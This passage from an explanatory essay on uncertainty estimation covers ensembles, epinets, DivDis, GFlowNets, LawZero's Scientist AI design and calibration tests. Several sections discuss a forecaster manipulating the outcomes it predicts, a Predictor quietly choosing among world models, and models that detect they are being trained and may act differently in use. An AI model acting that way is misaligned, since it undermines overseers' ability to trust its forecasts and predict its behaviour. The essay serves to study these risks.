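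Ensembles came closer to the posterior than variational inference did, although many researchers regard them as non-Bayesian. More surprisingly, the most faithful approximation to the posterior was no better than a single network on distorted images (last column), and clearly worse than an ensemble.

A plausible explanation is that the posterior keeps the prior's spread of values for parameters that the data don't determine. These values do no harm on familiar images but can affect predictions on distorted ones. Izmailov and colleagues used standard priors over parameters, which were not designed to express which explanations of the images were plausible.

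### One network with a random index

Osband and colleagues avoid distributions over parameters. They judge a system by its joint predictions, meaning its forecasts for several cases at once. If blue rough containers burst at random half the time, the chance that two of them both burst is 25%. Under the laboratory's three explanations, the chance is 45%, because probably either both containers will burst or neither will. An ordinary network that forecasts 50% for each container cannot represent this difference.

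An epistemic neural network can hold several explanations at once because it takes a random index $z$ as input along with the case $x$. Each value of $z$ gives its own consistent set of predictions for all cases. If the predictions for a case vary with $z$, the system is uncertain in a way that more data might resolve. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) points out that an ensemble is a special case in which $z$ selects the member.

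The version that Osband and colleagues recommend, the epinet, is a small network attached to a large one that has already been trained:

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma_{\text{learned}}(\phi(x), z) + \sigma_{\text{fixed}}(\phi(x), z)$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the large network's output, and $\phi(x)$ is its internal activity, which the epinet takes as input. The fixed part has random parameters, so its output varies with $z$ from the start. Training adjusts the learned part until the total fits the data for every likely $z$, which cancels the variation on inputs like those in the training data. Much of the variation can remain on other inputs.

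On ImageNet, adding an epinet to a frozen image network gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, and the whole system had fewer parameters than two ensemble members. Accuracy on single images hardly changed. However, the way predictions vary on unfamiliar cases depends on the epinet's random part, whose form and scale the designer has to choose, and there is no guarantee that any value of $z$ will correspond to the explanation "surface decides".

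### Training for disagreement

In all these methods, chance or the prior determines whether the system includes a rival explanation. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with digits and vehicles, separately trained networks all relied on the digits, so averaging them did not help. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) instead train a system to find conflicting explanations.

Their example is a collection of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could look at the animal and another at the background, and both would be perfect on these photographs. The method, DivDis, also needs photographs without labels from the setting where people will use the system, including some of cows on sand. It trains one network with several output heads, each of which makes its own prediction, to minimise

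$$\sum_i L(f_i) + c_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i; f_j) + c_2\sum_i R(f_i)$$

The first term measures how badly each head fits the labelled photographs. The second is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled photographs, which is lowest when one head's prediction reveals nothing about the other's. Rewarding opposite predictions would not work, because a head could reverse every prediction of another while still using the same feature. The last term prevents a head from making the same prediction for every unlabelled photograph, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the balance between the terms.

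A person then labels a few photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that gets the most right. A single photograph of a cow in the desert may be enough to choose between the heads.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of land birds and waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird during training. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. When the ensemble used the same labels to choose its better network, its score rose only to 36.0%, so the gain came from finding a different explanation. With 4 labels from the new setting, DivDis beat two other methods that had 128.

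On the digits and vehicles, DivDis was over 75% accurate, while standard methods did no better than guessing. It also scored 90.4% at detecting tumours in images from a new hospital, against 86.7% for the best rival method tested. The results were weaker on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group with or without labels that identified the groups. A rival scored 81.1% when its developers could use those labels, but 40.6% when they could not.

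The laboratory would need a pile of untested containers that included blue rough and red smooth ones. Suppose the pile held all four kinds in equal numbers. A and B would then make statistically independent predictions, so two heads could learn exactly those explanations. But C predicts a burst whenever A or B does, so it is not independent of either, and the training objective would penalize it. If a blue rough container then burst, the system would choose B and predict that red smooth containers are safe, although C also predicted the burst and predicts that red smooth containers are unsafe. DivDis also keeps only one head at the end, so it no longer holds several explanations unless somebody changes that step.

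### When disagreement disappears

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, question whether disagreement between members adds much in ordinary ensembles. Like others, they found that members disagree more on unfamiliar images, but each member is also less sure of those images. When they compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which individual members were equally unsure, the members disagreed by nearly the same amount. They also found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy and calibration, and that it tended to improve on a small network's predictions for the same images as the ensemble did.

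This is strong evidence against relying on an ordinary ensemble to detect rival explanations. With A and B, each network would be confident, and only their disagreement would reveal a problem. Abe and colleagues' ensembles did not show such confident disagreement noticeably more often on unfamiliar images. But most of those images were new or distorted pictures of familiar categories, which is a milder change than separating two cues that had always appeared together. A larger network's good calibration also doesn't mean that it represents the alternatives separately.

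Disagreement can also shrink as networks grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) explains how, using ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose half of all trained networks forecast 5% for a blue rough container and half forecast 95%. Each network then differs from the overall average by 45 percentage points, but the average of a group of 100 networks typically differs from it by only about 4.5 points. With very large groups, every group forecasts 50%, so the groups don't disagree and the usual formula classifies all of the uncertainty as chance, even though the networks inside each group still disagree.

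Kirsch proposes that a wide network may average over many internal parts in a similar way. In experiments with handwritten digits, wider networks' predictions differed less from one another, while their accuracy stayed about the same. This fits a theoretical result that, under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks learn the same function whatever their starting parameters. The tiny container model shows that a single network can average this way. With $a=b=3$, it fits the records as well as A or B does, and forecasts 50% for a blue rough container. A hundred copies with those parameters would make identical forecasts.

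Disagreement can still be useful after it falls. In the digit experiments, wider networks were slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing, because the ranking of images by uncertainty held even as the amounts of uncertainty shrank. Kirsch also recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large networks into varied sub-networks. Internal averaging is still a hypothesis, and Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations could account for the results.

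### What is feasible for large models

*probly*, a software library by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), converts existing models into ensembles, dropout models, evidential and credal networks, and other kinds, so users don't have to build each one from scratch. Hofman, Damke and colleagues also used it to compare the methods. When a system could decline to classify some ImageNet photographs, a single ordinary network was highly competitive. Ensembles were clearly better at detecting images unlike anything in the training data. They also did well when a system had to choose which CIFAR-10 images people should label next, but mainly because they were better predictors. Even with randomly chosen images, they matched a single network that used a good selection strategy.

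Wang and colleagues list several ways to get an ensemble's predictions from one network, including batch, masked and packed ensembles, which use fewer computing resources. Edeling and Coveney instead restrict Bayesian inference to a few directions. *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2026) develops a way to find such directions in larger networks, and cites evidence that the resulting estimates can be comparable to those from inference over all the parameters.

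The largest network that Edeling and Coveney tested has 1.6 million parameters, which is tiny beside modern language models. It generates chemical structures as strings of characters. With its parameters fixed, 8,692 of 10,000 strings described valid molecules. With their preferred scaling, this number fell to 6,863 when they varied the parameters in one direction and to 4,435 when they varied them in three. With the standard Bayesian scaling, the output barely changed. Highfield (2026), a co-author of Coveney's, cautions in *How Science Works*, an account of the research, that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's false statements.

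For language models, it is more practical to vary only a small part of the network. Developers often fine-tune a model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. Laplace-LoRA applies the Laplace approximation to the added parameters, and Edeling and Coveney report that it makes fine-tuned models better calibrated. They suggest extending their own method in the same way. But every variant then shares one pretrained network. Chang and colleagues found that models differing only in their post-training seed behaved almost identically on safety prompts, so varying the added parameters may reveal little about explanations that pretraining has already settled.

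The methods for language models in Hofman and colleagues' library keep the parameters fixed, draw several answers to the same question, and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. This is practical for any model that can answer a question more than once. On its own, it measures total uncertainty, so a model that is unsure of a fact can get the same score as one that faces a question with many good answers. The library also includes a method that tries to separate these two sources of uncertainty by having the model answer clarified versions of the question.

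## Can a system reason over explanations that people can read?

Two networks in an ensemble may make different predictions for a blue rough container, but nobody can read "colour decides" in one and "surface decides" in the other. The laboratory's list of three explanations is readable, so a person can notice that it leaves out the age of the seals and add an explanation that includes it. But when explanations can combine many conditions, there are far too many to list and weigh one by one.

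An alternative is to train a single network to write explanations. The network has one fixed set of parameters and represents uncertainty by how often it writes each explanation. Out of a thousand attempts, it should write A about 500 times, B about 400 and C about 100. Researchers call this amortised inference because the computation in one long training run is spread over many quick answers afterwards.

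### Sampling explanations with GFlowNets

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object piece by piece and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its score. If the objects are explanations, the score is the prior times the likelihood, which is easy to calculate for any one explanation. A GFlowNet doesn't have to calculate the sum over all explanations, which is the hard part of Bayes' rule.

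In the container example, an explanation is a list of conditions, any one of which makes a container burst. The network starts with an empty list and adds either "red" or "rough". It then stops or adds the other condition. Stopping after "red" gives A, stopping after "rough" gives B, and adding both in either order gives C. All three explanations have the same likelihood, so we can use their priors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 as scores.

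We can picture probability as water flowing from the empty list to the finished explanations, where the amount that reaches each explanation equals its score. Two routes lead to C, and we can let them carry 0.05 each. Then 0.55 flows through "red" (0.5 for A and 0.05 for C) and 0.45 through "rough". So the network should start with "red" 55% of the time and then stop 91% of the time (0.5/0.55). If it starts with "rough", it should stop 89% of the time. These choices produce A, B and C in proportion to their scores.

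The network has to learn these probabilities by trial and error. One common training rule requires that, for every route to a finished object $x$,

$$Z \prod_t P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) = R(x) \prod_t P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the partly built object after step $t$, $P_F$ is the probability of each forward step, and $R(x)$ is the score. $P_B$ is the share of an object's flow that arrives by this route, which is one half for each route to C. $Z$ is the total flow, which the network also learns. After building an explanation, the network compares the two sides of the equation and adjusts its probabilities to bring them closer.

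Suppose an untrained network makes each choice at random and starts with $Z = 1$. It reaches C through "red" 25% of the time, but the right-hand side is 0.05, so training makes that route less likely. It also reaches A 25% of the time, but the right-hand side for that route is 0.5, so training makes it more likely.

The rule has to hold for every route, including routes the network never takes. Suppose the network always starts with "red", then stops 91% of the time, and has learned a $Z$ of 0.55. Both sides of the rule then agree on every route it takes, so training on its own output doesn't correct anything. But it never produces B, and its forecast for a blue rough container is 13% instead of 50%. Only an attempt that starts with "rough" would reveal the error. Developers therefore make GFlowNets take some random steps during training, but with thousands of possible pieces, these steps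 may never lead to a good explanation.

Causal graphs, in which arrows lead from causes to effects, suit this method well. The network starts from a graph with no arrows and adds one at a time, never creating a loop. There are 25 possible graphs with three variables, 29,281 with five, and more than four billion billion with ten. Deleu and colleagues used GFlowNets for this problem in 2022, and Bengio and colleagues cite that work as an early implementation of their approach. If the data cannot show whether violent games cause aggression or aggressive children choose violent games, and both graphs have the same prior, a well-trained network will generate each equally often. Anyone can read the graphs it generates and see what they have in common.

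### From world model to Predictor

Scientist AI extends this idea from graphs with a few variables to theories about anything that people can put into words. The 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues has a world model, which generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts keep track of uncertainty. People could ask for the reasons behind any step of an explanation, as scientists do when they review each other's work.

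They also propose using the system's probabilities to choose experiments. The laboratory could calculate how much each test would reveal, on average, about which explanation is right. Testing a blue rough container would give 0.71 bits, a red smooth one 0.69, and another blue smooth one nothing. Choosing the test with the highest figure takes only forecasts and arithmetic, so the system doesn't need to be trained to pursue goals.

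LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal where Bengio is scientific director, is now building the system. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the 2026 version as a generator that proposes hypotheses and an estimator that judges how probable they are. Only the estimator has to be neutral, so the generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the estimator evaluates them fairly. The paper compares this design to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues calls the generator the Explainer and the estimator the Predictor.

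### Separating claims from facts

Most of what people know about the world exists as text, and much of that text is false, biased or intended to persuade. The proposed remedy, contextualisation, uses another program to rewrite each record before training as either a fact or a communication act, which states that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, which is true even though his claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements count as facts.

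Suppose a supplier's brochure claims that its rough containers never burst. The dataset records that the supplier wrote this, and whether it is true is a latent variable, which the system can't observe and has to infer. The supplier would write this with a probability of 90% if it were true and 60% if it were false. The brochure therefore raises the probability of the claim from 50% to only 60%, and more copies of the same brochure wouldn't raise it further.

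Most areas of life have few verified facts, so the system might learn very little about how to use the factual form. The design therefore also requires that whenever a record shows that someone made a claim, the truth of that claim be among the hidden variables that might explain the record. Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if many people say the Earth is flat, the system should find a better explanation than that they are right, such as that they belong to a group with shared false beliefs.

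Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it. Some statements will be hard to classify. For example, "Container 14 survived" might be a measurement or only a technician's report of one, and if the program wrongly marks it as fact, the system will treat it as certain. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may occur and suggest data-quality checks and more cautious answers where safety is at stake.

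### How the Predictor uses explanations

The Predictor takes a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the hypothetical example of a 0.05 probability that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model, by contrast, calculates how likely each word is to come next.

The Predictor can answer immediately or get help from the Explainer. For a blue rough container, the slower method might work like this:

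1. The Explainer proposes a relevant statement, such as "Colour alone decides which containers burst."
2. The Predictor estimates from the records that this has a 50% chance of being true, and the system draws "true" or "false" with that probability.
3. The Predictor estimates the risk given the result, which is 5% for "true" and 95% for "false".
4. The system repeats this, possibly with other statements, and averages the results.

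The average approaches 50% with enough repetitions, but with only twenty it would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. The system can also show people the statements it used.

Unlike the laboratory's table, this can usefully give some weight to explanations that are not on any list, because "Colour alone decides" can be false even if nobody has thought of an alternative. But in that case the Predictor has to produce the 95% without an explanation to guide it.

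The same network assigns probabilities to the explanations and makes the forecast, so putting explanations into words does not by itself make them accurate. If the Predictor has learned to rely on colour, it may give "Colour alone decides" a probability of 99%. The forecast will then be as overconfident as that of an ensemble whose members have all learned A, but the mistake will be in a sentence that anyone in the laboratory can read and dispute.

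### Forecasts that change what they predict

An accurate forecaster may still be dangerous if it can influence what it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose. To avoid giving the Predictor a similar incentive, its developers must never reward it for the effects of its predictions. LawZero calls this consequence invariance.

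The rule excludes the usual way of training assistants, which rewards answers that people like. It also prevents developers from saving several versions of the Predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out best after release. They are still allowed to record the outcomes and use them as data in a later training run. The rule would be hard for a company to follow strictly, because withdrawing a model that disappoints customers and keeping one that pleases them also selects for consequences.

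The Predictor still has to forecast how its own answers will affect the outcome. Suppose the staff turn down the heat when they hear a high forecast, so that the real risk is 50% minus half the announced risk. If the system announces 50%, the risk falls to 25% and the forecast is wrong. If it announces 33%, the risk is also 33%. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence. That would give 50%, which is accurate only if nobody acts on it.

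In the 2026 version, the Predictor instead estimates what would happen if the system released a given number, and a separate program searches for a number that would remain correct after its release. Sometimes more than one number would, as with a rumour that could cause a run on a bank. The program then has to choose between them using explicit rules that people can inspect. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, ensuring that the Predictor answers such hypothetical questions accurately remains an open problem.

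Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Roughly, if swapping two possible futures leaves the prior unchanged, the training process must not favour one over the other. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and forecasts can influence the direction. Up and down are mirror images, so an invariant predictor that pushes the number towards 10 from one side of zero must push it equally hard towards −10 from the other. It therefore cannot drive the number to 10 from every starting point, but it could drive it to zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on whether an outcome has a suitable counterpart, which is hard to establish for real disasters.

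### What the July 2026 paper proves

Bengio and colleagues argue separately for the Predictor's accuracy and its safety. The accuracy argument, which underlies epistemic caution, is that with enough computation the Predictor should approach the posterior. The safety argument concerns what could go wrong before it reaches the posterior.

They call a Predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, even though a guardrail withholds answers that the Predictor itself judges too risky. They then group all possible Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the parameters are random. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share within a group. At every stage of training,

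$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R$$

For example, if $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. This follows because the dangerous share of each group is at most $C \times R$, so the share across all groups cannot be larger. The limit is useful only if $C$ and $R$ are small enough, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly. If $R$ were 1% and $C$ were 1,000, the limit would be 10, which is uninformative because a probability never exceeds 1.

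They argue that $R$ is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. One of their examples is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

Bengio and colleagues call this calculation illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the number is tiny almost entirely because the calculation does assume it. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, one shortcut caused mistakes across the whole test set. Similarly, a guardrail might have learned that slow changes in a user's mood are harmless. If 1% of Predictors shared this misconception, and it caused all 10,000 misjudgements, $R$ would be at least 1%, even if none of these Predictors had a hidden goal.

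The argument for a small $C$ is that training does not reward harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. That seems right for harms that require deliberate planning, but less so for easily learned misconceptions, because training favours explanations that are easy to learn. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. The search could refute the claim that $R$ is small if it found many, but it could not prove the claim.

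People who doubt these estimates can rely on a simpler result. With unlimited computation, the Predictor matches the posterior, so it is as safe as the posterior. This guarantee requires the posterior to be safe enough when the system uses it to answer many questions in a row, and it gives no protection against a Predictor still in training.

The paper as a whole also depends on several assumptions:

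- At least one correct causal model is among those the system can consider and has a prior weight above zero.
- The data reveal more and more about the true causes, and nobody has selected them to mislead the system.
- Statements keep their intended meaning, including in areas where the system has seen few verified facts.
- Training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on the questions that people actually ask.

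The first assumption is less demanding than it was for the laboratory's list of three. The models can be computer programs of any length, and Bengio and colleagues argue that these can express every known scientific model. "Old seals burst" is therefore on the list. But exact inference over this list is intractable, so in practice the Explainer has to propose that explanation, and it may not do so if the records never mention seals. Bengio and colleagues reply that their guarantees hold in the limit of large data and computation, and that until then the system should abstain when it is very uncertain. Abstaining helps only if the system's uncertainty is high where its approximation is poor.

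The argument in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) does not cover the resulting harm if the Predictor honestly reports a posterior risk of 5% for the container with the old seal and the container bursts. The paper also excludes deliberate misuse and larger systems that use the Predictor to act.

### Do the statements keep their meaning?

The design relies on the Predictor treating "this container is safe" as a statement about the container. The Predictor might instead learn to estimate whether a well-informed person would call the container safe. Most of the data fit both readings, because they give the same answer whenever well-informed people are right. They give different answers when those people are wrong, which is when an honest forecast would be most valuable.

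Bengio and colleagues reply that the truth is usually the simpler explanation. One fact about a chemical compound can explain laboratory measurements, articles in several languages and the failure of a factory that ignored it. A theory about what people say would have to explain each of these separately. The Predictor also has to give consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictions of the same statement. This argument is good where measurements are plentiful, but weaker for questions about what people want or why a war began, because the system learns about these almost entirely from what people have said.

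They say developers need to test these assumptions. One test would be to ask the system the same question in both forms, "x is true" and "an expert said x", and check whether its answers differ when they should. They also acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to reveal everything it has learned. The Predictor's network could contain information that never appears in the Explainer's statements.

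Raymond D raised a related objection in an online forum comment on the 2025 paper. Several world models may fit the data, each with its own consistent set of answers, and a very capable system could choose between them without anyone noticing. A system that matches the posterior can't choose, because it must give weight to all of them. But real training stops short of the posterior, so some room for choice remains. The 2026 safety theorem is meant to limit how often training would produce a dangerous Predictor as a result.

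### Can a system that only predicts keep up?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system needs either experiments or assumptions about causes, because several causal models can fit the same observations. It also argues that a system that isn't allowed to explore will always lag behind those that experiment through reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before their effects and that people are usually right when they talk about causes. The author answered that a system limited to such assumptions would only be indexing what humans already know.

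Some questions do require experiments, but the Predictor doesn't have to perform them. Its data can include clinical trials and other experiments that people have already run. If somebody has heated a blue rough container and recorded the result, the Predictor can learn as much from the record as it would from heating the container itself. If nobody has, it should report 50% and recommend the test. Waiting for a person or another program to run the test is slower, which could be a serious disadvantage in fields where experiments are cheap and fast, such as software.

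Developers could remove much of this disadvantage by building an agent around the Predictor. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this is the next step after using the Predictor as a guardrail. The program would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and choose actions accordingly. But a program that searches through many actions may find one that scores well only because the Predictor is wrong about it. Part of Bengio's answer is that the system would also estimate how far to trust each probability, and reject questions it can't answer reliably. The July paper's safety guarantee does not cover such an agent.

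Raymond D also argues that it is easy to build an agent from a predictor. For example, a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player once someone plays the moves it rates highest, even though the program itself has not changed. He concludes that Bengio and colleagues distinguish too sharply between agents and other systems. A reply to his comment defends the approach without relying on that distinction. It describes a range of training methods, from rewarding a system for a company's share price over many years to training it only on the answers it gives. It argues that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it depends on distant effects in the world. On this view, the Predictor would be safer than a system trained by reinforcement learning, even if nobody can guarantee that it is harmless.

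The July paper supports its claims about competitiveness with arguments and contains no experiments. Bengio and colleagues argue that the new format keeps all the information in ordinary text, so a Predictor could in principle do whatever a language model does with the same data and computing power. They have not shown that training achieves this in practice, or how much extra computation the explanations would require.

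Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero is testing each component at increasing scales. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for this work. In one experiment described on LawZero's research page, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when someone had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. That would make it harder to predict its behaviour in use from its behaviour in training.

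The full design is to train the Predictor from scratch, because a pretrained language model has already learned to imitate people. For a first test that needs less compute, Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data with the new objective to see whether its reasoning becomes more accurate and its behaviour safer.

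## How can one test whether a system's uncertainty is right?

The test that Bengio and colleagues suggest requires a way to tell whether the model's probabilities have improved. A probability is harder to check than a plain answer, which is either right or wrong. If a system gives a container a 59% risk of bursting, neither a burst nor a survival shows that 59% was the right number.

### Scoring forecasts

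A scoring rule penalizes a forecast based on what happened. The rule is proper if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty by reporting what they believe. The log score, which gave the penalties in bits for the containers, is proper. So is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a burst as 1 and survival as 0.

The red smooth container has a risk of 59% under the laboratory's weights. The table gives the average penalty for four possible reports, assuming that 59% is correct. The last column uses the unsquared difference between forecast and outcome.

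| Reported risk | Brier score | Log score (bits) | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 59% | 0.242 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 95% | 0.372 | 1.82 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.410 | infinite | 0.41 |

Forecasters get the best expected Brier or log score by reporting the probability they believe. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper, because a forecaster who believes an event is 59% likely would minimise the expected difference by reporting 100%.

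For the Brier score, a little algebra shows why honesty pays. If the real chance is $q$ and the report is $p$, the average penalty is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

No forecaster can avoid the first term, and the second is zero only if $p = q$. Scores are therefore good for comparing two forecasters on the same cases, but less useful for judging one forecaster alone, because $q$ is unknown. An average penalty of 0.25 could come from perfect forecasts of coin flips or from poor forecasts of something predictable.

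### How calibration error misleads

Researchers often report expected calibration error. They sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the event happened. The error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

Errors can cancel inside a bin. If a system gives 41% to containers that burst 59% of the time, and 59% to an equal number that burst 41% of the time, a bin from 40% to 60% will contain both groups. The average forecast and the burst frequency in that bin are both 50%, so the calibration error is zero even though the system gives the higher forecast to the group that bursts less often. Narrower bins prevent this but hold fewer cases. In a bin of 25 fair coin tosses, the share of heads will typically miss 50% by about 8 percentage points, so even a perfect forecaster appears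 to have an error. A forecaster that gives every case the base rate, like the one that always answered 50%, still gets a perfect calibration score.

### Why one outcome per case is not enough

A more basic problem is that, even with unlimited data and a proper score, one label per case isn't enough to separate chance from a model's ignorance. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 50% to every scan in a large group. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, with the model unable to tell them apart. If each scan has one label, half the labels will be "cast" in both situations, so no score computed from those forecasts and labels can distinguish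 them.

One might hope to train a model to report its own ignorance anyway. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, analyse learners such as evidential networks, which report a spread of possible chances. A common way of training them penalises the average Brier score of chances drawn from that spread. If the spread has mean $m$ and variance $v$, and the outcome is $y$, the penalty is

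$$(m-y)^2 + v$$

Any spread in a learner's belief therefore adds to the penalty. A learner that knows nothing about a coin might spread its belief about the chance of heads evenly from 0% to 100%. On a fair coin, its average penalty is 0.33, while a learner that claims to be certain the chance is 50% gets 0.25. Training favours claiming certainty as much after ten tosses as after a million. After a single toss that lands heads, a learner gets the lowest penalty by claiming to be certain that the coin always lands heads.

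Developers can counteract this by adding a second penalty, with a weight $\lambda$, for departing from an even spread. If this penalty applies to each toss, the best report is roughly a bell curve with variance $\lambda/2$, regardless of the number of tosses. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the learner always stays uncertain by about 10 percentage points. Bengs and colleagues prove that the learner is certain from the start if $\lambda$ is too small, and that its uncertainty never disappears if $\lambda$ is too large. In their simulations of ten tosses of a fair coin, the learner reported complete certainty at $\lambda = 0.00001$ and almost complete ignorance at $\lambda = 10$. At the larger settings, its uncertainty shrank with more tosses, as one would expect if the simulations applied the second penalty once to the whole record rather than to each toss.

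The Bayesian objective from the container example also applies that penalty once, so the data gradually outweigh it. Bengs and colleagues accept that Bayesian learning works in this sense, but the amount of uncertainty then depends on the prior. They argue that epistemic uncertainty has no true value to compare that amount with. Hofman and colleagues found that evidential networks were consistently worse than a single ordinary network at deciding which ImageNet photographs to leave unclassified, and were among the worst methods they compared at detecting unfamiliar images.

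### Asking twice

A model's ignorance can be measured if each case has two independent outcomes. Suppose two doctors each give a yes-or-no reading of every X-ray. On ambiguous scans, all four combinations of answers occur equally often, while on clear scans the doctors always agree. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses such pairs to train a model to predict both answers, with the first available as input when it predicts the second. The first answer doesn't help a model whose probabilities are already right, so if it changes the forecast, the model was missing something about the case.

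Suppose a model forecasts 50% heads for every coin in a bag. If all the coins are fair, seeing one toss land heads tells it nothing about the next toss of the same coin. Now suppose that half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half only 10%, and the model can't tell which is which. Two tosses of one coin then both land heads with probability $0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.41$. After one head, the chance of another is $0.41/0.5$, or 82%. Writing $p_1$ for the forecast before looking and $p_2$ for the forecast after seeing the same outcome once, the variance of the true chances around the forecast is

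$$p_1(p_2 - p_1) = 0.5 \times (0.82 - 0.5) = 0.16$$

The square root is 0.4, which is how far 90% and 10% each lie from 50%. Johnson and colleagues prove that this works for any model calibrated on pairs, without assuming anything about how the outcomes arise.

They tested it on CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people labelled each of 10,000 small photographs. The models had to predict what share of people would choose each label. The table compares the squared error each method predicted for itself with its actual squared error. In the harder version, the researchers added categories and scrambled the middle of each photograph.

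| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Trained on pairs (best version) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its members disagreed no more than before. Its ordinary calibration error also stayed at 0.03, so neither measure showed the increase in error. The other methods trained on the same labels as the pair method but treated each label as a separate example.

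The idea also works for text. In an artificial task, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of pi. A 10% probability for "That is 7" could reflect uncertainty among ten digits, in which case showing the model the same answer from an expert would raise the probability to 100%. It could also reflect ten ways to phrase a digit the model has learned, in which case the probability would stay at 10%. If $p_1$ is the probability before the expert's answer is shown and $p_2$ is the probability after, $1 - p_1/p_2$ is an upper limit on the chance that the statement is false. That limit is 90% in the first case and 0% in the second. The observed share of false statements was usually a little below the limit, but $p_1/p_2$ was sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model.

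Ahdritz and colleagues extend the approach to any number of labels per case. A predictor that reports a mixture, such as "half of these scans have a 0% chance and half have 100%", is higher-order calibrated if the mixture matches how the true chances are distributed among the cases that receive that report. Two labels per case are enough to estimate aleatoric uncertainty when it is measured with the Brier score, but entropy requires more. On CIFAR-10H, estimates became more accurate with more labels. The photographs with the largest epistemic share mostly showed objects that people recognised easily, but from odd angles or in tight close-up. Those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly blurred or ambiguous, and their labellers disagreed.

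Comparing a model's predictions with two outcomes of the same case is the most convincing way available to test epistemic uncertainty, but it doesn't work for events that can happen only once, such as a patient's recovery or the bursting of a heated container. When the second outcome is another person's opinion, the test measures how well the model predicts opinions, so a model that misreads a scan in the same way as all the doctors will pass.

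### Forecasting several cases together

The laboratory can't heat one container twice, but it can heat two blue rough ones. Its 50% forecasts, scored separately, get the same penalty as those of a forecaster who treats the containers as independent coin flips. But its joint forecast for both containers gets an average penalty of 1.45 bits if its weights are sound, compared with 2 bits for the coin-flip forecaster. For ten containers, the figures are 3.9 and 10 bits.

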